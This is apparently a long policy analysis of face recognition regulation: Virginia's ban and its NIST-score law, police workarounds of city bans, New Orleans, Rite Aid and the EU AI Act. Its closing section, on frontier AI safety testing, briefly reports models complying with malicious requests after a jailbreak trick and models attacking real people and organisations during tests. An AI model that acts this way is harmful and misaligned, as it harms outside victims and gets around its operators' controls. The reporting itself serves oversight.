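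Purchase records could better show how test results affect sales. NIST's rankings change several times a year, so researchers could check whether companies win more contracts after moving up, compared with similar companies whose rank stayed the same. They could also check whether buyers pay attention to false positive rates for different groups or only to overall rank. If sales rise after any appearance in the test, even a poor one, buyers are probably responding more to NIST's name than to the products' accuracy.

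## Writing a test score into law: Virginia and other cases

In 2022 Virginia replaced a ban on face recognition by local police with a law that required a minimum NIST test score. This is the clearest case so far of a test result taking the place of a ban. The law expired on 1 July 2026, and the ban returned.

### The ban of 2021

The ban grew out of a newspaper investigation. *The Virginian-Pilot* found that gang detectives in Norfolk had been using Clearview AI's app to identify suspects without city leaders' knowledge, according to PW Perspective's *Virginia lawmakers ban police use of facial recognition*. Lashrecse Aird, a Democratic member of the state's House of Delegates, responded with a bill, and no lawmaker voted against it.

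The governor approved the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2021) in April 2021, and it took effect on 1 July. It barred local and campus police, but not the state police, from buying or using face recognition unless the legislature passed a statute expressly allowing it. Any such statute would have to give the police department "exclusive control" of its system. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* (2021) that this condition ruled out Clearview and other commercial products.

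### What replaced it

In March 2022, eight months after the ban took effect, the Virginia General Assembly voted to replace it with SB 741, *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022). The new law let local, campus and state police use face recognition for 14 purposes, including identifying people they reasonably suspected of a crime, finding missing people, identifying the dead and detecting fraudulently obtained driver's licences.

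Police could not track an identified person through public places in real time, or use live video to build a database of faces. Each local department had to publish a policy at least as strict as a state model, and the model had to require a second examiner to check every initial result. Departments had to record all their searches, publish yearly totals and notify the local government 30 days before buying a system. An operator who ran a search for an unauthorised reason committed a misdemeanour, and the department had to dismiss anyone who did so twice.

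The law also kept matches out of the sworn statements that police use to show probable cause for a warrant, although a defendant could use a match as evidence of innocence. This is stronger than a policy that calls matches "leads", because police must find other evidence. But it may also keep a judge from learning how police found the suspect. If a witness picks the software's candidate from a photo line-up, as one did in Robert Dillon's case in Florida, the officer can cite the witness and leave out the search. The judge then has no reason to suspect that the line-up contained a lookalike.

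The scandal behind the ban had been about detectives secretly using a private company's database, not about wrong matches. SB 741 addressed the secrecy by requiring public policies and reports. It also dropped the exclusive-control condition, which had kept Clearview out, and added one about accuracy. Police could then use Clearview again, though the company could keep an officer's search picture only for auditing.

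### Who wanted the change

Police had lost a tool they used often. Scott Surovell, the Democratic senator who sponsored the bill, said Fairfax had run more than 12,000 searches (Pope, 2022, *Despite some opposition facial recognition measure moves forward*). The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) says several murders in Northern Virginia after the ban "loomed large" in the debate. A retired police major told a committee that the technology had helped in thousands of cases with no misidentifications. It is hard to see how he could have known there were none, since a false lead may never come to light.

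Companies wanted the change too. Clearview hired six lobbyists, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. The company was lobbying for an accuracy requirement that, as Weiss (2022) noted, its latest NIST results already met. Aird told Reuters that companies wanted a model they could use to defeat bans across the country. The Reuters article, which Carrier Management republished, also reported Surovell's more favourable view that the lobbyists had come prepared to balance individual liberties with the needs of police.

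Test results seem to have made the repeal easier. Reuters wrote that recent studies had eased lawmakers' reservations, citing NIST's evidence of progress and a Homeland Security test that found little variation by skin tone and gender. But the Homeland Security results came out in April, after the legislature had voted. That month the federal General Services Administration reported that major face recognition tools had disproportionately failed to match African Americans. Lawmakers who supported the bill talked mostly about crime and efficiency.

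They also argued that the bill would put controls on the state police's use of facial recognition. "The state police are using this technology," said Jay Leftwich, the Republican sponsor in the House of Delegates. "Do you want them to use it with guardrails or not?" The state police did own a facial recognition system, but they later reported no searches in 2022, 2023 or 2024, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025).

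Opponents wanted different things. Marcia Price, a Democratic delegate, cited the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit and asked why police should have the technology at all, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022). Others objected to searches of billions of pictures taken from social media and wanted the governor to veto the bill or add a warrant requirement, according to Fairfax Connection's *Privacy Advocates Urge Veto*. Surovell replied that courts could not handle 12,000 warrant requests and that police need no warrant for a line-up. The workload is a real difficulty, but the critics might have welcomed a rule that reduced the number of searches.

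### What the law required of an algorithm

SB 741 required the algorithm to achieve "at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more relevant datasets in a NIST report, and to show "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.

A true positive rate of at least 98% means that the software misses no more than 2% of the people it should find. The law set no limit on false positives, so software that declared every pair of photographs a match would have satisfied its literal wording. Such software would find 100% of true matches for every group. NIST prevents this in one-to-one tests by fixing the false match rate before it counts misses, but that protection comes from NIST's method rather than Virginia's law.

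The words "one or more" allowed a vendor to rely on its best dataset. The law did not define "minimal" or specify whether the variation had to be small in misses, false positives or both. NIST's 2019 study had found much larger differences between groups in false positives than in misses.

Several accounts made the rule sound stricter than it was. Insurance Journal reported that software needed an accuracy rating of at least 98% across all demographic groups, and Biometric Update described a maximum error rate of 2% for every group. Even the *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's training document for prosecutors and police, applies the 98% figure "across all demographic groups". Officers who read it could reasonably believe that the state had guaranteed 98% accuracy for every group, which it had not.

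The Security Industry Association supported the law and called NIST's programme the world standard for independent testing. It also acknowledged that the programme was not set up "to establish or certify an accuracy standard". Virginia officials therefore had to decide for themselves which results in NIST's tables counted as a pass.

### How the state drew up its list

The job fell to the state's purchasing division. Its June 2025 list, in Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), went to police chiefs, sheriffs and campus police. An algorithm could qualify in either of two ways:

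- at least 98% true positives on five or more datasets in NIST's one-to-one test
- at least 98% true positives on three datasets in NIST's one-to-many test

This was stricter than the law, which required one dataset. The directive also instructed departments to confirm with the vendor that they were getting the exact version that had passed, which addresses the problem that a tested prototype can differ from the product sold. The list included specific versions from Clearview, Idemia and other companies. The directive repeated the requirement of "minimal" demographic variation but set no numerical limit.

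The one-to-one route is hard to justify, because police use the software to search a database. A 98% score can also be easy to reach. According to Biometric Update, the Iris ID algorithm that ranked 112th on a NIST dataset of border photographs missed 1.08% of matching pairs. At least 112 algorithms therefore cleared 98% on that dataset, though not necessarily on the five that Virginia required.

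NIST set the false match rate in that comparison at one in a million. At the same threshold, a search of a gallery the size of Clearview's would produce about 10,000 false matches. Clearview would have to use a much higher threshold or show officers only the top few results, and a one-to-one score doesn't measure how accurate a search would be in either case.

### When the culprit is not in the database

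The one-to-many route tests the right task, but it has a different problem. According to the heading on the state's list, the figures are for "R=1, T=0". This means that only the first candidate counts and that the threshold is zero, the setting that NIST labels "Investigation". Virginia's score was therefore:

True positives = 1 − FNIR = searches that rank the right person first ÷ searches for people who are in the gallery

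Counting a search as a success only when the right person ranks first is fairly demanding. It avoids an objection that Gerchick and Cagle of the ACLU raised to a 98% rule, that a search could count as a success if the right person appeared anywhere in a long list.

But every search in this calculation is for someone who is in the gallery. When the culprit isn't in the gallery, a search without a threshold always returns the wrong people, however good the algorithm is. Virginia's score therefore doesn't measure false matches in those searches.

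Suppose police run 1,000 searches and the culprit is in the gallery for 500 of them. An algorithm that scores 98% puts the right person first 490 times and the wrong person first the other 510 times. The table shows how often the top candidate is the right person if the algorithm does as well on police pictures as it did in the test.

| Searches in which the culprit is in the gallery | Top candidate is right, 98% algorithm | Top candidate is right, 99.9% algorithm |
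|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 90% |
| 50% | 49% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

Raising the pass mark to 99.9% would hardly help. How often the culprit is in the gallery matters far more, and no vendor test can measure that for a police department.

A trained examiner can reject many wrong candidates, partly because they tend to get lower similarity scores. But NIST reported in 2019 that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first with a score too low to distinguish a true match from a false one. Under Virginia's rule, an algorithm got full credit for those searches.

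The biased software that British police used would have scored very well on this measure. When run without a threshold in the National Physical Laboratory's test, it missed so few people that its miss rate could hardly differ between groups. A regulator who looked only at true positives would have approved it and overlooked the large racial gap in its false positives.

The best defence of Virginia's rule is that police searches are meant to produce candidates for a person to review. Without a threshold, a search will inevitably return some wrong candidates, so it makes sense to choose software by how seldom it misses the right person. The law dealt with wrong candidates through the second examiner and the ban on using matches for probable cause. This design is reasonable, but the protection against wrongful arrest came from those restrictions, while the score mainly helped police avoid buying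 software that would miss suspects.

### Hardly anyone used it

SB 741 required the Department of Criminal Justice Services to analyse how police used face recognition and to recommend improvements, including ones related to race and gender. The agency's study, published in November 2025, found that no police department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024, so the agency had nothing to analyse and made no recommendations.

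The department then surveyed 199 local and campus police departments to find out why, and got 154 usable responses. Three departments said they had used face recognition. Two of them had withheld their data to protect current investigations, which the law allowed, and the third did not know it had to report.

Of the other 151 departments, 132 had never considered face recognition. They could give more than one reason. About half (67) said they lacked the money, 57 had never thought about it, 37 lacked the staff and 22 did not expect it to help with their cases. Eight cited difficulty with the state's model policy or reporting rules, and one wrote that it would not spend tax money on "unknown moves by the legislature". The other 19 departments had considered the technology and decided against it, 13 of them because of money.

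The state police ran no searches either. They stopped using their system in March 2024 and had not replaced it by the end of 2025, according to Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026). The *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2024* had said that NIST "periodically conducts quality assurance testing" and linked to a one-to-one test of the system's algorithm. But the system was for searching mugshots, a one-to-many task, and NIST had tested the vendor's algorithm, not the state police's own installation.

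These findings do not show that the score rule worked. It could not have prevented many wrongful arrests if almost nobody used the technology, and the reasons departments gave for not using it had little to do with NIST. The survey did not offer a lack of approved products as a reason, so it could not have revealed much about the rule's effect on purchases. The other conditions may have mattered more than the eight complaints suggest, because training, record-keeping and a second examiner all require money and staff time.

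The findings are also probably incomplete. The survey went only to police departments, although the approved list also applied to sheriffs. One department said it could get access through partner agencies if needed. A survey would also miss officers who use an app without telling their chiefs, which is close to what happened in Norfolk before the ban.

Reported use after the ban was lifted was still far below Fairfax's 12,000 earlier searches. The ban may have had a lasting effect by ending programmes that departments then had no money to rebuild, but the study names no departments, so it cannot show whether Fairfax was one of them.

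At least one department has since started using facial recognition. Police in Bristol, a city of under 20,000 people, began using Clearview on 1 June 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept. launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*. Only two employees could run searches. The department's 27-page policy barred searches with artists' sketches and required a trained examiner to confirm each candidate. The chief said a result should be "treated like an anonymous tip". Bristol chose an algorithm that the state had approved, so the approval requirement applied to at least one purchase. But most of the programme's safeguards were rules for staff, which the department could have adopted with any algorithm.

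### The ban comes back

SB 741, the 2022 law, was set to expire on 1 July 2026, and the attorneys' council lists no extension among the laws passed in 2026. The original ban is back in force for campus police, according to the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*. SB 741 had changed the rules for local police in the same way, and all its provisions expired together, so the ban should apply to them again as well.

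Bristol would now need express permission from the legislature to continue, and the restored wording would again require exclusive control of the system. The original ban never covered the state police, however, and their section of the Code of Virginia, *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, was in effect only until the same date. If they bought a new system today, neither the ban nor the 2022 conditions would apply.

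The study was due eight months before the expiry date, which would have given lawmakers time to act on it. It explained why police had not used the technology but gave no evidence about whether the score rule made it safer. A test on solved cases would have produced some evidence without live searches, but the law did not require one.

### Other ways to write testing into law

Washington State passed a law in 2020 that requires testing but sets no pass mark. Agencies must test a system "in operational conditions" before they use it for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. They must also require the vendor to give independent testers a technical means to check the system's accuracy and look for unfair differences between groups. If the testers find a material difference, the vendor has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce it.

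This design improves on Virginia's by calling for operational testing and attaching a consequence to a bad independent result. But the law gives outsiders the means to test without requiring anyone to do it, and because it sets no minimum score, an agency can decide for itself that its results are good enough.

NIST's digital identity guidelines, Special Publication 800-63-4, cover how federal agencies confirm who is signing up for or logging into an online service. To keep out impostors, the guidelines require systems that compare faces one-to-one to have a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better. They treat misses separately. Virginia could have set a similar limit for searches, but police would then have had to use a threshold and accept more misses.

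Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is much broader. It requires high-risk AI systems, including many used in policing and hiring, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. "Appropriate" is as vague as Virginia's "minimal", and may have to be, since one number could not suit both a face search and a program that sorts job applications. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use, which at least gives buyers a specific claim to check. The Act also prohibits some uses, however accurate the system is.

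The Australian government tested a contested technology alongside a law that made its use more common. In November 2024 Parliament required social media companies to take reasonable steps, from December 2025, to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Companies therefore needed ways to tell users' ages, such as estimating age from a face or checking an identity document. The government had commissioned a trial of these tools, and the trial concluded in 2025 that age checks could be private, efficient and effective, though no single method suited every situation.

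Parliament had passed the law before the trial results came out, so they could not have influenced its decision. The results could still reassure the public and help companies choose a method. The law did not require a trial score for a product to be used.

The law changed what companies did. They removed 4.7 million underage accounts, according to the regulator's first results, which Biometric Update reported. That figure does not show how many children got past the checks or how many adults the checks wrongly blocked, the two error rates a pass mark would have needed to limit.

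## What bans and use limits do that a test cannot, and how they fail

A pass mark such as Virginia's does not address objections to face recognition that works. Gerchick and Cagle of the ACLU argue that even a perfectly accurate system would be dangerous because a government could use it to follow people to a protest or a doctor's office. The ACLU therefore supports a federal moratorium on the use of face recognition by police and immigration agencies.

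The psychologist Rob Jenkins told Canada's parliament that twenty years earlier he used to tell everyone facial recognition systems didn't work. Now he more often says that "the trouble with these facial recognition systems is that they do work", according to openparliament.ca.

### How better accuracy can make surveillance easier

False matches limit how many people a camera network can look for. Suppose the software falsely matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, and police give it a list of 20 wanted people. If 100,000 people walk past, it will raise about two false alerts. If police instead load 10 million driver's licence photographs, each passer-by will produce about ten false matches, and the system will be useless.

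If the false match rate falls to one in 10 billion, searching the same 10 million photographs will produce a false match for only about one passer-by in 1,000, and police could identify almost everyone on the street. The improvement that protects innocent people when the watch list is short also makes a very long list practical. These figures are invented and assume that comparisons are independent.

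Poor accuracy has stopped a surveillance programme before. In 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, used live face recognition in a busy neighbourhood. The ACLU obtained the logs, which showed many errors and not one correct match to the police database. The department admitted it had not used the software for months. In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, Stanley (2026) credits the failure with helping to end the push for such systems that followed the September 2001 attacks.

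NIST's tests have probably sped up progress in face recognition. That progress has made the problem worse for people who object to being watched, and another round of testing will not help them. Keeping the software inaccurate is not a good answer either, because it would harm the people it misidentifies to protect everyone else's privacy.

### Whether a limit on purpose is enough

Supporters of the technology reply that rules on its use can prevent abuse without a ban. When San Francisco banned government use in 2019, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation said that "good oversight and proper guidance" would be enough, according to Fortune (2019). The legal scholar Gikay, in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*, also argued against a complete European ban on live identification by police.

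A warrant rule, for example, would apply however accurate the software was. An officer with a picture of a robber would have to persuade a judge that the search was justified, and an officer who wanted the names of everyone at a demonstration would fail to do so.

A ban also gives up benefits. In May 2025 ten inmates escaped from a New Orleans jail. After state police sent out their details, a private camera network spotted two of them in under ten minutes, and police arrested one of the two, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). Police might have caught him anyway, but few people would object to that search.

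The warrant argument is convincing for a search of one photograph after a crime. It is weaker for live cameras, because the software has to scan everyone who passes to find one person. A judge can limit the list of people being sought, but not who gets scanned. Once the cameras are up, adding thousands of names takes little effort, so the protection depends on the people who control the list continuing to obey the rule. The record of restrictions on American police gives some reason to doubt that they will.

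### City bans and the officers who worked around them

By May 2024, 21 American cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to ban police from using face recognition, according to a Security Industry Association count reported by MacMillan (2024) in *The Washington Post*. MacMillan found that officers in two of the largest of these cities had asked other agencies to run searches for them.

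San Francisco police made at least five such requests after the 2019 ban, and none returned a match. A police spokesman said the requests had violated the city's ordinance, but the department faced no consequences from the city. He would not say whether the department had disciplined anyone.

The city council in Austin, Texas, tried to stop police from getting around its ban on face recognition by also forbidding city employees to use "information obtained" from the technology. Austin police still received the results of at least 13 searches from officers in Leander, a suburb with access to Clearview AI, and had explicitly asked for at least six of them. One Austin officer replied, "That's him! Thank you very much." The Austin department said it had never authorised the searches and would review them.

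Other workarounds may not break the rules. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said police circulated pictures of suspects to neighbouring agencies, which might then run a face recognition search without being asked. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) notes that police can also take tips from shops that use the software. A Pittsburgh councillor warned his colleagues in 2020 that their ban was "window dressing" because city police were already using face recognition through the state.

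These cases show that police sometimes got around the bans, but not that the bans were useless. Five searches are known in San Francisco and 13 in Austin over several years, compared with the 12,000 or more that police in Fairfax, Virginia, reportedly ran before that state's ban. The true numbers could be much higher, because officers rarely mention face recognition in their reports, and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it. Still, an officer who has to email a colleague in another town will probably search less often than one with the app on his own computer.

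San Francisco's five cases became known because the city requires its police to report each year on the surveillance technology they use. Without a reporting requirement, a ban could appear to work for years even if it was failing.

### New Orleans tries a ban, then conditions

In November 2020 a local news site reported that New Orleans police had been using face recognition despite years of denials. The city council banned the technology the next month, along with predictive policing software, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance* (2020).

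As violent crime rose, several places, including New Orleans, reconsidered their bans on facial recognition, in what Dave (2022) described for Reuters as an American "comeback" for the technology. New Orleans' homicide reports had risen 67% over two years compared with the previous two. Police, the mayor and a coalition of businesses and civic groups wanted the technology back, and in July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to allow it. The mayor called it a "force multiplying tool" (City of New Orleans, *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance*, 2022).

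In August the council added conditions. Police could search only for missing people or specific suspects in violent crimes, and could not use the software as a general surveillance tool. They had to send each picture to a state centre, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match. They had to report their searches to the council every quarter. The ordinance did not require a judge's approval, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

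The reports gave the council evidence that no vendor test could supply. In the first nine months, police made 15 requests, 14 to identify Black men and one to identify a Black woman. One request broke the rules and police cancelled another. The remaining 13 searches produced five possible matches. Two were bad matches, a third named a man who had apparently not been near the homicide, and the other two cases were still open. No one matched had been arrested, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023).

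Thirteen searches are too few to judge the technology, but their results fall well short of what supporters of repeal promised. They also suggest that the city had lost little under the ban, at least in searches of this kind.

Meanwhile, some officers were using a much more powerful system. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, began adding face recognition to its private camera network in early 2023. More than 200 cameras scanned for people on a watch list and sent their names and locations to officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) linked the network to dozens of arrests, at least four of them only for nonviolent crimes. None of the arrests appeared in the department's reports to the council.

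Project NOLA claimed at least 34 arrests, while the official route had helped with one by spring 2025. Investigators had complained that the official route was slow and often found nobody, which helps explain why officers went around it and is a real drawback of the safeguards. But the comparison leaves out Project NOLA's errors, because nobody published a full list of its alerts or counted the false ones. Lagarde would not name the maker of his equipment, so residents could not have looked up a test score for it.

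Even a good score would have resolved little. A privacy researcher who obtained thousands of pages of police records told Stanley that the police had no process for deciding who went on the watch list, and that staff had added associates of apparent gang members whom they found on social media. He also found shared passwords, and videos of suspects in folders that anyone could open. More accurate matching would have made it easier to track people who should never have been on the list.

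The police chief suspended the alerts in April 2025, two months after the *Post* began asking for records. Emails show that officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects that November. When the researcher complained, the department replied that such requests did not count as a "use" of face recognition. The district attorney had compared the group's tips to a neighbour reporting a crime she sees from her window. That comparison might be fair if Lagarde had acted alone, but in many cases police had asked him for help.

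The council considered an ordinance that would have made the arrangement legal, but a sponsor withdrew it in August 2025, saying it needed more study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Agaro (2025) argued in *Project Dystopia*, written for the privacy group EPIC, that the city should restore the 2020 ban because police had been unable to follow even modest limits. A ban would be harder to misread than a list of conditions. But the officers who ignored the conditions could have ignored a ban too, and police had used the technology before 2020 while the city denied it. The ordinance most obviously lacked a penalty that somebody was willing to impose.

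### Promises that companies made themselves

In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it.

These moratoria withheld a product regardless of its accuracy, which a test score cannot do. But they bound only the companies that declared them, and a company can end its own moratorium at any time. Police could still buy from Clearview, Idemia and other specialists, so the total effect on police use was probably small. The companies' decisions may have mattered more as a signal to lawmakers that even sellers wanted rules.

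Clearview set a narrower limit of its own by forbidding police customers from sharing their access with outsiders, and in 2023 it told them it would restrict the export of search results. The officer in Leander appears to have got around this by pasting pictures into emails, as MacMillan reported.

### Rite Aid's alerts and the five-year ban

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. It built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them low-quality pictures from security cameras and employees' phones. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff acting on these matches followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police.

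In one five-day period, the software generated more than 900 alerts for a single image in the database, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. The FTC said most entries in the database carried the instruction "Approach and Identify". Anyone could see without a benchmark that one person could not have been in all those stores, but the company had no procedure for tracking false matches.

Many of the failures the FTC listed concerned testing. Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before installing it, or asked its suppliers whether anyone else had, and did not monitor its accuracy afterwards. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. A competent trial in a few stores would probably have revealed much of this. A high NIST score would not have fixed the other failures, which were bad photographs, poor training and instructions telling employees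 to confront people based on an alert.

In December 2023, the FTC announced a settlement that banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and ordered it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. For any other automated biometric security system, Rite Aid would have to assess and control the risks, tell customers when it added them to the database, and stop using the system if it could not control the risks. It was sensible to make the company stop first and provide evidence before resuming, because it had ignored thousands of errors.

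The ban came too late to end the harm. Rite Aid said it had used facial recognition only in a pilot in a limited number of stores and had stopped more than three years earlier, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. The order kept Rite Aid from resuming and served as a warning to other retailers, but only after eight years of use.

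### The EU's prohibitions

The EU's AI Act bans some uses outright, however accurate the system is. The ban on live identification applies only when police, or someone acting on their behalf, identify people remotely and in real time in a place open to the public. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the ban does not cover unlocking a phone with a face or searching recorded footage later, which the Act treats separately.

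The ban has three exceptions. Police may use the technology to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*.

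These exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law allowing them. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they may start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours. Two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. This is close to the warrant rule that critics of bans propose, with a ban as the default. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* tells campaigners that countries can also prohibit all live use by police.

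The wording leaves a gap, because a private body that looks for criminals on its own behalf falls under the Act's rules for high-risk systems instead of the ban. The legality of a European version of New Orleans's Project NOLA could therefore depend on whether it was working for the police or alerting them on its own initiative.

The Act also prohibits building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, as Clearview did, and here too better matching is no defence. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists individual risk assessments for law enforcement as another banned use. This ban applies to predictions, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime, so police may still use software to support a human judgement that rests on facts about a crime. It generally does not cover forecasts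 of where crimes will occur, like those in the Portland contest.

There is little evidence yet about whether the prohibitions work. They have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them were not due to apply until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), countries were still designating the responsible authorities in May 2026, and most of those consulted saw too little practical experience to justify changing the list. A police force that ignored the ban in the first 18 months therefore faced a lower risk of enforcement than the ban's wording suggests.

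The EU has nevertheless extended its list of prohibitions. The same report found that the existing ones did not cover AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. In June the European Parliament approved a ban on such "nudifier" apps as part of a package that otherwise simplified the law, according to its *AI Act* (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A benchmark competition would be perverse here, because it would reward more realistic images, which do more harm.

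### Combining tests with restrictions

A legislature could prohibit a use until products pass a test. This would suit people whose main concern is error, and the public would no longer have to put up with a bad product while its maker improves it. Jenkins told the Canadian parliament that the technology would keep changing during a moratorium, which is a good reason to test again at the end instead of relying on the evidence that prompted the moratorium.

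If the moratorium ends automatically when a system passes, the result also settles whether the surveillance is acceptable, which the competition doesn't test. For people who object to being watched, the ban would last only until engineers built a system that passed. It would be better to require a pass before the moratorium can be lifted but leave the decision to a vote. The test should also cover false matches and the people who review them.

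A second design permits use only for listed purposes and only with tested products. Virginia's 2022 law took this form, and so does the House bill that combines court orders with NIST testing. Under this design, a weak test does not undo the whole law, but the list of purposes has to be short, because permission to investigate any crime would leave most of the surveillance objection unanswered.

*Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2024 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, says that concerns about poor performance and concerns about harmful use need different remedies. It recommends that NIST continue a "vigorous" testing programme to address performance. It also recommends a framework for assessing risks before deployment, federal guidelines and, where needed, new legislation to address harmful use. The report calls a ban on all face recognition impractical,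 but says that some uses may deserve prohibition.

Its proposed questions go well beyond accuracy. One is whether anybody would have identified you in the same setting before the technology existed. An algorithm could have the same error rate at an airport and at a protest, but a passenger boarding an aircraft would have shown a passport anyway, while a protester in a crowd would usually have remained anonymous.

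The parts of these designs answer different objections:

| Part of the law | Objection it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum score in a vendor test | Error, and unequal error if the test counts false matches by group | Poor images, careless officers and surveillance |
| Test of an agency's whole system | Error and unequal error in practice | Abuse, and uses that are wrong even when they work |
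| Permitted purposes and a warrant | Abuse, and much of the objection to being watched | Wrong matches in authorised searches |
| Ban on a particular use | All four, if police obey it | Lost benefits, and secret or outsourced use |
| Search records, disclosure and penalties | Abuse and evasion | Whether the permitted use is right |

Disclosure, in the last row, has had the least attention and would have made the most difference in Austin and New Orleans. The National Academies want police to tell people when face recognition helped to identify them. A defendant who knows about the search can question the match and ask whether the search was legal, which gives somebody outside the department a reason to enforce the rule.

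## Who tests frontier AI models, and what a bad result leads to

A defendant who learns about a face recognition search can challenge it. Outsiders have a harder time challenging a frontier model, because the developer owns it, runs most of the tests and usually decides how much anyone else may see.

A safety evaluation checks whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as hacking, or behaves dangerously, for example by getting around its operators' controls. Few of these evaluations are benchmark competitions. Testers mostly examine one developer's model at a time, often before its release, and may keep the results confidential.

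### Government testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST but works very differently from the face recognition programme. It tests American models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the government had renegotiated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

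CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none. This access is valuable because a public model may refuse to help with a cyberattack it is able to carry out, which would hide the ability from a tester.

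The announcement gives no results from any of the 40 evaluations. It lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims, so a developer that gets a bad result can decide for itself what to do. NIST has no power over companies in its face recognition tests either, but it publishes every score under the developer's name, so buyers can see who did badly.

CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", using it to promote American products as a whole. A gap that large is useful to a buyer,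 but it would be little help to somebody choosing between two American models.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, created a second federal route for testing models. National security agencies would develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and use it to identify "covered frontier models". The government would then ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they released such a model even to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the White House completed the details in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official Rozen quoted did not explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. The framework was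 still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the standard, and that the agencies keep the final decision. The extra assessment would add time, though the centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts.

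Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train on them and a realistic test of hacking may teach people to hack. But NIST hides its photographs and still publishes its methods and scores. If the threshold and the results are secret too, nobody outside the government and the company will know whether a model did badly or whether anyone responded.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, also needs developers' consent to test their models before release. In September 2026 reports emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give it their new models. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. Anthropic had resumed access by December, when the institute described tests of a pre-release version of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in *How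 AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Still, an evaluator that loses access for a few months could miss the chance to test a model before its release.

During the institute's recent tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations", according to Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The attacks showed why the institute's work is useful, but also that the tests themselves can be dangerous. NIST's face recognition tests pose no comparable danger, because an algorithm that does badly on stored photographs cannot harm anyone outside the laboratory.

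### Flaws that developers fixed

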